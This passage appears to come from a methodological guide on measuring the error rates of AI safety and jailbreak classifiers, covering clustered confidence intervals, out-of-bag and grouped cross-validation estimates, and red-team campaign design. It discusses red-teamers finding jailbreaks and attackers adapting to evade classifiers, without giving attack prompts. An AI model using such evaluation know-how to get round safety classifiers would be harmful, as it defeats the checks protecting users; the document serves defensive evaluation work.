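There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common threshold of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold. They write that the standard method can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters but unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones.

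One dominant cluster is the worst case. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations of 201 clusters in which one cluster held half the data. Tests that should have rejected a true value 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. To see why, suppose one attacker supplies half the data and has a miss rate 20 points above the true average, while everyone else is close to average. The overall estimate is then 10 points too high. But the dominant attacker is only 10 points above that estimate, so the formula gives a standard error of about 5 points instead of 10. Whatever the size of the dominant attacker's deviation, the estimate is about two standard errors from the truth, which is at the edge of the 95% interval.

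The jackknife handles this better. It leaves out one cluster at a time and recalculates the rate:

standard error = √((J − 1)/J × Σ(p₍ⱼ₎ − p)²)

where p₍ⱼ₎ is the rate without cluster j. Leaving out the dominant attacker moves the estimate by 10 points, so the standard error is about right. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested such methods on 50 simulated clusters sized like the numbers of companies registered in each US state, where Delaware has more than half. They held up well. But no formula can tell a developer how a second attacker as prolific as the first would behave.

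Confidence intervals from small test sets can be unreliable even when no cluster dominates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. For clustered questions, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors contained the true rate less often than they should. Intervals from a Bayesian model contained it about as often as they should. The model assumes that each cluster has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean and spread are estimated from the data. The comparison somewhat favours this model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. The Bayesian model is still a sensible choice for twenty or thirty attackers, and it takes only a few lines of code.

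### Intervals for a forest's out-of-bag error

Statisticians have published confidence intervals for the out-of-bag error, but these treat the training examples as independent. Marques (2021), in *Confidence intervals for the random forest generalization error*, records whether each example's out-of-bag prediction is wrong, then bootstraps those results one example at a time. For 4,601 emails in a spam dataset, this gives a 95% interval of 4.1% to 5.4%. If the spam came from a few dozen campaigns, the interval for the error on new campaigns would be much wider.

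Even when examples are independent, intervals can be too narrow because the out-of-bag errors are related. In classification simulations with 110 training examples, Samyak and colleagues found that simple 90% intervals missed the true error 17% to 28% of the time, instead of 10%. Marques got close to the intended rates with 500 and 1,000 examples, so the problem may matter less in larger datasets.

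Samyak and colleagues offer two corrections that don't require training more trees. The first calculates how the out-of-bag error would change if one example had slightly more weight, including the effect on the votes for other examples. The second, the jackknife-after-bootstrap, estimates the error without that example by using only trees that weren't trained on it. In the same simulations, the first method's intervals missed 1% to 15% of the time, while the second's missed at most 1.5% of the time because they were wider than necessary.

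To adapt these methods to red-team data, a developer has to change the unit from the prompt to the cluster at every step:

- The forest must sample whole clusters, and the mistakes must come from cluster-level votes. Otherwise the interval surrounds the wrong number.
- The bootstrap must draw clusters, as in the steps above.
- The two repairs must change the weight of a whole cluster, or leave it out, and use the number of times each tree drew that cluster.

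The jackknife-after-bootstrap also needs more trees. Scoring Ben's prompts as if Chloe had never taken part requires trees trained on neither attacker's prompts, which make up about 13.5% of the forest, or about 400 trees out of 3,000. There appear to be no published tests of these cluster versions. The plain cluster bootstrap is easier, but it ignores how each attacker's prompts affect the votes on other attackers' prompts, so its intervals are probably a little too narrow.

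### When the classifier misses nothing

If the classifier catches every harmful prompt, the standard error is zero and no bootstrap resample contains a miss. Both methods then give an interval of 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. The intra-cluster correlation can't be estimated either, because there is no variation to divide between and within clusters.

An exact bound is still available if the attackers are independent. Suppose a share q of all attackers would get at least one prompt past the classifier. The probability that none of 60 attackers does so is (1 − q)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. This is the 95% upper bound on q. Dividing 3 by the number of attackers gives approximately the same bound.

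| Attackers, none successful | 95% upper bound on the share who would succeed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula doesn't include the number of prompts. If the 60 attackers wrote 100 prompts each, treating all 6,000 as independent would give a bound of 0.05%, about a hundred times too low. That bound would be valid only if every attacker were equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

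*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports no events in 141 trials grouped into nine clusters. The upper bound is 30% if each cluster is counted once. But the cluster sizes ranged from 1 to 30, which reduces the effective number of clusters to 5.4 and raises the bound on the rate per trial to 42%. Putting an effective number into a formula for independent trials is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, but it is much better than treating the 141 trials as independent.

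Whether an attacker counts as defeating the classifier still depends on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. In 20 attempts, the chance is 18%. A bound from 60 people who each tried 20 times therefore doesn't apply to attackers who try hundreds of times, as some teams in LLMail-Inject did. A developer should fix the number of attempts in advance and report it with the bound.

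### Thresholds set at a very low false positive rate

A service with millions of ordinary users may want to block no more than 0.1% of harmless prompts. The developer sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of the harmless prompts score above it. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

If those ten are independent, the true false positive rate probably lies between about 0.05% and 0.18%. But if the harmless prompts come in 1,000 clusters of ten, and the top ten are all from one cluster, such as a chemistry teacher's quiz questions, then the developer has seen false positives in only one cluster out of 1,000. The exact 95% interval for one in 1,000 runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. With a million harmless requests a day, that means between about 25 and 5,600 would be wrongly blocked.

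This uncertainty also affects the false negative rate. If the quiz questions had not been in the data, the threshold would have been lower and the classifier would have caught more attacks. An interval computed at a fixed threshold omits this uncertainty. To include it, the developer should resample harmless clusters as well as harmful ones and choose a new threshold in each resample. About 37% of resamples will omit the quiz, and if the threshold is much lower in those, the threshold depends on that one cluster.

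Out-of-bag scores are noisier than the full forest's scores, because only about 184 of the 500 trees vote on each prompt. If 70% of all possible trees would classify a prompt as harmful, the share among 184 trees will typically be off by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the full forest. The extra noise pushes some harmless prompts into the top 0.1%, so the threshold will probably be slightly too high for the released classifier, which will then miss more attacks than necessary. Growing several thousand trees nearly removes this problem.

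Adding trees doesn't make up for having too few clusters. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier wrongly flags prompts from fewer than 0.1% of harmless clusters, a developer needs about 3,000 independent harmless clusters with no false alarm in any of them. With 300, the developer can at best show that the rate is below about 1%, even if each cluster contains thousands of prompts.

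## What only a separate test can show, and how to build it

A held-out test removes the leak that affects the out-of-bag error only if the developer holds out whole clusters. Holding out a random fifth of the prompts hardly helps, because most of them share a cluster with prompts that the forest was trained on.

In the invented example from before, a tree is wrong on 2% of prompts if it has trained on a sibling and on 20% if it hasn't. If a held-out prompt has one sibling, there is an 80% chance that the sibling is in the training data, and each tree then has a 63% chance of drawing it. So about 51% of the trees have trained on the sibling, and the average tree's error is 10.9%, compared with 8.6% for out-of-bag votes. In clusters of ten, both methods give 2.0%. The true error on new clusters is 20% for both cluster sizes.

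Repeating the random split doesn't reveal the problem. Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested their best jailbreak classifier on 30 random splits, and its false negative rate averaged 1.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Every split could put the same types of jailbreak in both the training and test sets, so the small spread isn't reassuring. Fomin's random held-out test was misleading in the same way.

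### Where leaving out clusters is not enough

A forest's cluster-level out-of-bag error estimates error on new clusters, as a grouped held-out test does, but without setting data aside. If a developer has a forest and plenty of well-identified clusters, a separate test is worthwhile mainly for questions the developer can't answer by resampling the training data.

The most common of these questions is how well the classifier will do on later campaigns. Cluster-level out-of-bag error treats campaigns as exchangeable, so the trees that vote on a March campaign may have trained on campaigns from April to December, which a classifier in use in March could not have done. Some of the later attackers may have copied the March attackers' tricks.

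Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this effect on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The size of the rise depends partly on how they built the data. They drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates on a website, using visitors' votes to imitate how attacks become popular. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut its misses from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A developer who plans to update a classifier weekly therefore needs a test that also updates it weekly.

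The effect of testing on later data varies a lot between problems. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), a study of sorting Android malware into types, one method scored 21.6 on a random split but only 6.2 when all the training data came before the test data. By contrast, *PP3D* (2025) tested a web scam detector on campaigns collected well after its training data, and the detector still caught 97.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate is uncertain because 1% of the test's 500 harmless images is only five.

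Attackers who adapt to the classifier are a separate problem, because attacks written before the classifier existed can't be responses to it. Tests on fixed sets of attacks therefore overstate robustness against these attackers, as Nasr and colleagues argued in a 2025 study of twelve defences that Fomin cites.

The out-of-bag false positive rate has a similar weakness, because it is measured on the harmless prompts in the training data, which may differ greatly from a service's real traffic. Piet and colleagues discarded the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub for this reason, as they came from internet forums and were mostly about role-play and writing prompts. NVIDIA's forest appears to have been trained on the same collection. False positive rates on unfamiliar data can be very high. In *Semalith v1.4* (2026), the small safety classifier Semalith flagged 47% of 532 examples that a public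 dataset labels as safe, and IBM's much larger Granite Guardian flagged 55%.

A separate test is also necessary if the developer used the cluster-level error to choose settings or a threshold. As with the ordinary out-of-bag error, the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low, and the bias is larger with clustered data because each estimate is less precise. For example, if twenty settings all had a true error of 16% on new campaigns, and their estimates were independent with a standard error of 3.1 points, the lowest estimate would be about 10% on average.

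Estimating cluster-level error also requires knowing the clusters. If a platform recorded no identifiers, a developer has to guess from the text who wrote each prompt, and will miss some prompts that belong together. Recruiting new people to write test prompts avoids most of this uncertainty, though they may still borrow old templates. Having too few clusters is a separate problem, because each tree then trains on very few of them, and no split of five campaigns can show what a sixth would contain.

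Finally, most safety classifiers aren't bagged, so they have no out-of-bag votes. Their developers need grouped cross-validation or a grouped held-out test even to estimate error on new clusters. The same applies to a forest whose inputs come from a model trained on the labels.

### Splitting by date and campaign

The easiest way to approximate future attacks is to train on everything before a certain date and test on everything after it. The developer should leave out any campaign that was running on that date, so that no campaign has prompts in both the training and test data.

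*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows why splitting the data by date alone isn't enough. The study trained several classifiers, including a random forest, to detect network attacks. One split put the earliest 70% of each attack type in the training data and the latest 30% in the test data. The study also removed whole attack types from training and tested on those.

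| Classifier | Split | Known types detected | Left-out types detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | random | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random forest | by date | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | random | 100% | 40.2% |
| XGBoost | by date | 99.8% | 37.2% |

Splitting by date barely changed the results for known types, because every type was still in the training data. When types were left out of training, the forest dropped by about 24 to 30 points and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, dropped by about 60, although the two had looked equally good on known types. For red-team prompts, this suggests holding out the most recent campaigns in full.

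The result also depends on the split date. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) trained malware detectors on data from each year between 2014 and 2018 and tested them on the years that followed. Performance varied so much with the training year that the paper calls the effect "temporal luck" and recommends averaging over several splits. A developer with 15 campaigns could train on the first eight and test on the ninth, then train on the first nine and test on the tenth, and so on. This gives seven tests, each on a campaign later than any in training.

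The same attackers may appear before and after the cutoff date. If half of the attackers in the newest campaign also took part in earlier ones, the developer should report results on their prompts separately from results on newcomers' prompts, because the classifier may recognise the returning attackers' habits.

### Commissioning new attacks

A test on old campaigns can't include attackers who respond to the classifier. To include them, the developer has to freeze the classifier, including its embedding model, data preparation, forest and threshold, and then pay people to attack it. At least some of these people should be new to the project. If real attackers will be able to see whether a prompt was blocked, the paid attackers should see that too. The developer should record who wrote each prompt, when they wrote it, and how many attempts each person made, because these results will also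 be clustered.

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's production system this way. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. That is about 5 per million attempts. On an older system, red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, or about 19 per million. But the new system's rate is based on a single discovery, so even if all attempts were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the older system's rate. The researchers have other evidence that the new system is better, such as the longer time red-teamers needed to find the first vulnerability.

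The choice of attackers also affects the result. In an intermediate version of the system, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that worked on all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. A commissioned test therefore measures the classifier against attackers with a certain level of skill and amount of time, and the developer should describe both.

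Newly written prompts can be harder than old ones as well as less familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, got 91.0% of those right but only 33.8% of the new ones. The paper suggests that some classifiers may have trained on the public prompts. It also notes that the public prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid their purpose in a context, so the gap mixes the effects of familiarity and difficulty. A developer could separate the two by running both sets through a model trained on neither. If that model also does much worse on the new prompts, they are probably just harder.

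A new test may measure a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a released detector of prompt injections had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 new prompts. The paper concludes that the detector had memorised its training data. But the 200 prompts are ordinary requests, some harmful and some harmless, rather than instructions hidden in other text. Fomin found that the same detector caught 0% of direct harmful requests, which it may never have been meant to catch.

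### Removing near copies

Near copies of training prompts can get into a test set even when the developer has split the prompts by campaign, because attackers reuse public templates. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a classifier for AI agents whose developers guarded against this by generating the test prompts from templates and scenario descriptions that they had not used for training. They then removed every test prompt that nearly duplicated a training prompt.

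The search method limits what this can achieve. Semalith's developers looked only for exact copies. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their search for near copies misses translations, encoded versions and heavy paraphrases, and they plan to add a comparison of embeddings.

Removing near copies also changes which error the test measures. If a third of the prompts in a new campaign reuse known templates, a third in the next campaign may do so as well. The error on the whole campaign is therefore the better estimate of what will get through next time, while the error without the copies shows how the classifier handles attacks that don't reuse known templates. A developer can report both without further testing.

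### Testing on real harmless traffic

The best sample of harmless prompts is a random one from the service itself. Before launch, the developer can run the classifier in shadow mode, where it scores real requests without blocking any. Cunningham and colleagues did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and their system flagged 0.05% of requests. They had set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. On production traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat was therefore a reasonable substitute for real traffic, although the refusal rate on it was up to 2.6 times the rate in production.

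The share of requests flagged differs slightly from the false positive rate, because some flagged requests are real attacks. Someone has to read the flagged requests to find the false positives. A sample of traffic also shows roughly how common attacks are, which a developer needs to know to choose a good threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that the share of traffic that is attacks is often unknown.

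Attacks hidden in supposedly harmless traffic can distort a strict threshold. Piet and colleagues read 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic replies and found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.3% of all the WildChat prompts they used. That is enough to matter because a false positive rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless prompts allows only about 20 false alarms. If the researchers had left the 54 jailbreaks in and the detector had scored them highest, the threshold would have been high enough to let some of them through.

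If privacy rules prevent a developer from keeping real requests, the developer may still be able to check whether the training data resemble them. Goehausen and Sousa train a second classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, and expect it to do no better than guessing if the split is fair. A developer could run the same check inside the service, using harmless training prompts and live requests. If the second classifier easily tells them apart, the out-of-bag false positive rate may not hold for real traffic.

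### Using the test once

A test set stops being separate once its results influence the classifier. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge whether an AI system's replies are safe, used its test set only after making every choice of model on other data. That test set has 42,899 examples, but they come from 1,400 source items, each tried on four language models with four kinds of attack and two settings. Each item supplies about 31 examples on average, so a confidence interval that treats the examples as independent would probably be much too narrow.

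This rule is easy to break in small ways. Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers using whichever weights let the fewest attacks through on their test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a strict and a loose mode, and calculates its average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A user who has to pick one mode in advance can't expect that average. Goehausen and Sousa chose some thresholds on the same prompts they used to compare their detector with competitors, and warn that this "double-dipping" slightly inflates the results.

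Testing again after every fix is a more serious problem. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a classifier that isn't good enough. If the developer makes five attempts, each on an independent test of this kind, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Reusing the same prompts makes the attempts less independent, but it also lets the developer fix the classifier's failures on those prompts and nothing else. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) similarly warns that, in monitoring, an ordinary significance test can lose its validity if someone checks it at every step and stops as soon as the evidence looks sufficient.

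If the developer writes down the threshold, the error rates to report and the standard for release before opening the test, readers can see whether any of them changed afterward. Biswas lists which parts of the analysis were fixed in advance and labels the rest as exploratory. Biswas also describes three earlier versions of one measurement and explains why each was misleading. After the test, the developer can add the test prompts to the training data for the next version of the classifier, which will need a new test.

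### How developers test their classifiers

Many developers still rely mainly on public benchmarks, as the Qwen3Guard report and *Safety Reconstructed* do. *Safety Reconstructed* notes that the classifiers it compares were trained on mixtures of many sources, some of them not public, so a reader can't always tell whether a benchmark is new to a classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) makes this clearer by training three versions of a classifier on one dataset each and shading the results table to show which tests came from the same dataset as the training data.

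*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier, splits its roughly 1.26 million labelled prompts more carefully. A prompt, its harmless counterpart, its disguised versions and its translations all go to the same side of the split, because a classifier trained on the harmful prompt might recognise the topic of the harmless one without detecting the difference in intent. The final test set has 10,451 prompts, or 0.83% of the total. It comes from the same generation process as the training data, so it can't represent new attackers. The paper also reports results on seven public benchmarks, but four of them come from collections that also supplied training material.

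Goehausen and Sousa base their main results on random cross-validation and use grouped cross-validation only to diagnose leakage. They also run evaluations that leave out one dataset at a time. They leave attackers who respond to the detector to future work, and warn that the deployed version's results may differ because it was trained on additional internal data.

Of these developers, Anthropic comes closest to running the full set of tests. Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work was never used in training. They then commissioned new attacks on the finished system and measured how much real traffic it flagged. The new attacks gave a rate of serious discoveries per attempt, which helps compare systems but doesn't show what share of harmful prompts the classifier misses.

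Meta tested its Prompt Guard classifier on real jailbreaks from a dataset it had not used for training. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the classifier caught 97.5% of them at a false positive rate of 3.9%. Piet and colleagues later found that it caught 86.9% of their jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The stricter threshold may explain part of the difference, but one separate test doesn't establish how well a classifier will do on another source.

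### What a separate test costs

Holding out campaigns leaves fewer for training, and a test on only a few is imprecise. Suppose a company has 15 campaigns, and the classifier's miss rate varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 12 points. Holding out three removes a fifth of the campaigns from training and gives a test with a standard error of 12/√3, or 6.9 points. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from those three campaigns, the 95% interval extends about 30 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to be much use.

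Grouped cross-validation avoids most of this problem. The developer can divide the 15 campaigns into five groups of three and test on each group in turn after training on the other four, which gives a result for every campaign. The interval is then only about 7 points on either side, and the final classifier can train on all the data. Repeating the process with different groups makes the result depend less on how the campaigns were divided, but it doesn't add any campaigns and requires training more classifiers. Fomin notes that each round takes minutes for a linear probe but could be impractical for a model that needs long fine-tuning. For a forest, cluster-level out-of-bag error gives a similar estimate from a single round of training.

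To estimate error on new clusters, a developer with few campaigns should prefer resampling to a permanent held-out set. Resampling can't show how the classifier will handle future attacks, because grouped cross-validation reuses the same old campaigns in every round. Commissioning a new campaign provides evidence about future attacks without removing any data from training. It takes money and time, but its prompts can help improve the next version of the classifier.

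### A worked case

In this invented case, a company has 6,000 harmful prompts from 120 attackers in 15 campaigns. Each campaign had eight attackers, who wrote 50 prompts each, and no attacker took part in more than one campaign. The company trains three forests that differ only in whether it samples single prompts, whole attackers or whole campaigns for each tree. It releases the forest trained by sampling campaigns, freezes it, and runs a sixteenth campaign with eight new attackers.

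| Estimate | False negative rate | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary out-of-bag error | 3% | 180 of 6,000 |
| Leaving out attackers | 9% | 540 of 6,000 |
| Leaving out campaigns | 16% | 960 of 6,000 |
| Fresh campaign | 22% | 88 of 400 |

The rise from 3% to 9% probably reflects attackers' habits. When trees sample individual prompts, a tree tested on one prompt has nearly always trained on others by the same person. The 3% would be the right figure if the same 120 people went on writing similar prompts.

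The rise from 9% to 16% suggests that the forest also relies on what a campaign's attackers have in common, such as their instructions and the system they attacked. The better estimate is 9% if the company plans to repeat an old campaign with new people, and 16% if it plans a campaign with new instructions. Part of the rise may come from less varied training data, because a tree that leaves out one campaign trains on only about nine of the other 14. The released forest will have been trained on all 15 campaigns, so 16% could be slightly too high.

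The rise from 16% to 22% is the hardest to interpret. If the rates for the 15 campaigns have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is 12/√15, or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 6.6 points either side. It runs from 9.4% to 22.6%, so even an average of 22% would be just inside it. A single campaign can differ from the average by much more. The range in which one new campaign would usually fall is

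16% ± 2.14 × 12 × √(1 + 1/15) = 16% ± 27 points

where 2.14 is the multiplier from the t distribution for 15 campaigns. The fresh campaign is therefore no evidence that attacks have become harder to catch. It is no evidence against it either, because a rise of 6 points would be hard to detect with one campaign.

The company can look for further clues in its existing data. If the miss rates of the 15 old campaigns rose steadily over time, 22% may be part of a trend. If one of the eight new attackers wrote most of the 88 missed prompts, luck in recruitment is a more likely explanation. If the new attackers could see which prompts the classifier blocked, and their later attempts succeeded more often than their first ones, they were probably learning to evade the classifier. A second fresh campaign would help more than any of these checks.

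Until then, the company could say that the classifier misses about 16% of harmful prompts from new campaigns, with an interval from 9% to 23%, and that it missed 22% in the only campaign since release. It shouldn't give 3% as the miss rate for new attacks, even though the 3% comes from 6,000 prompts and the 22% from 400.

### Which estimate supports which claim

| Claim | Adequate estimate | What to report |
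|---|---|---|
| It catches more prompts from attackers and templates in the training data | Ordinary out-of-bag error, if clusters are large and appear in the same proportions in use | Both class-specific rates and the size of the largest clusters |
| It catches prompts from new attackers in a familiar kind of campaign | Cluster-level out-of-bag error or grouped cross-validation, by attacker | Number of attackers, how the prompts are weighted, and a clustered interval |
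| It catches prompts from new campaigns of the same general kind | The same methods, by campaign | Number of campaigns, each campaign's rate, and a clustered interval |
| It catches new types of attack | A test that leaves out one type at a time | The rate for each type, and which similar types stayed in training |
| It will still work in six months | Several splits by date with whole campaigns, then a fresh campaign | Dates, the rate for each split, and how often the classifier is retrained |
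| It withstands attackers who respond to it | New red-teaming of the frozen classifier | Number of people, their skill, hours, attempts, access and successes |
| It flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests | A sample of real traffic, with the threshold fixed beforehand | Number of users and requests, and who checked the flagged ones |
| The best of many settings has a certain error rate | A grouped test that played no part in the choice | Number of settings tried, and how often anyone has used the test |
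| A classifier that isn't bagged catches prompts from new clusters | Grouped cross-validation or a grouped held-out test | How the clusters were found, and a clustered interval |
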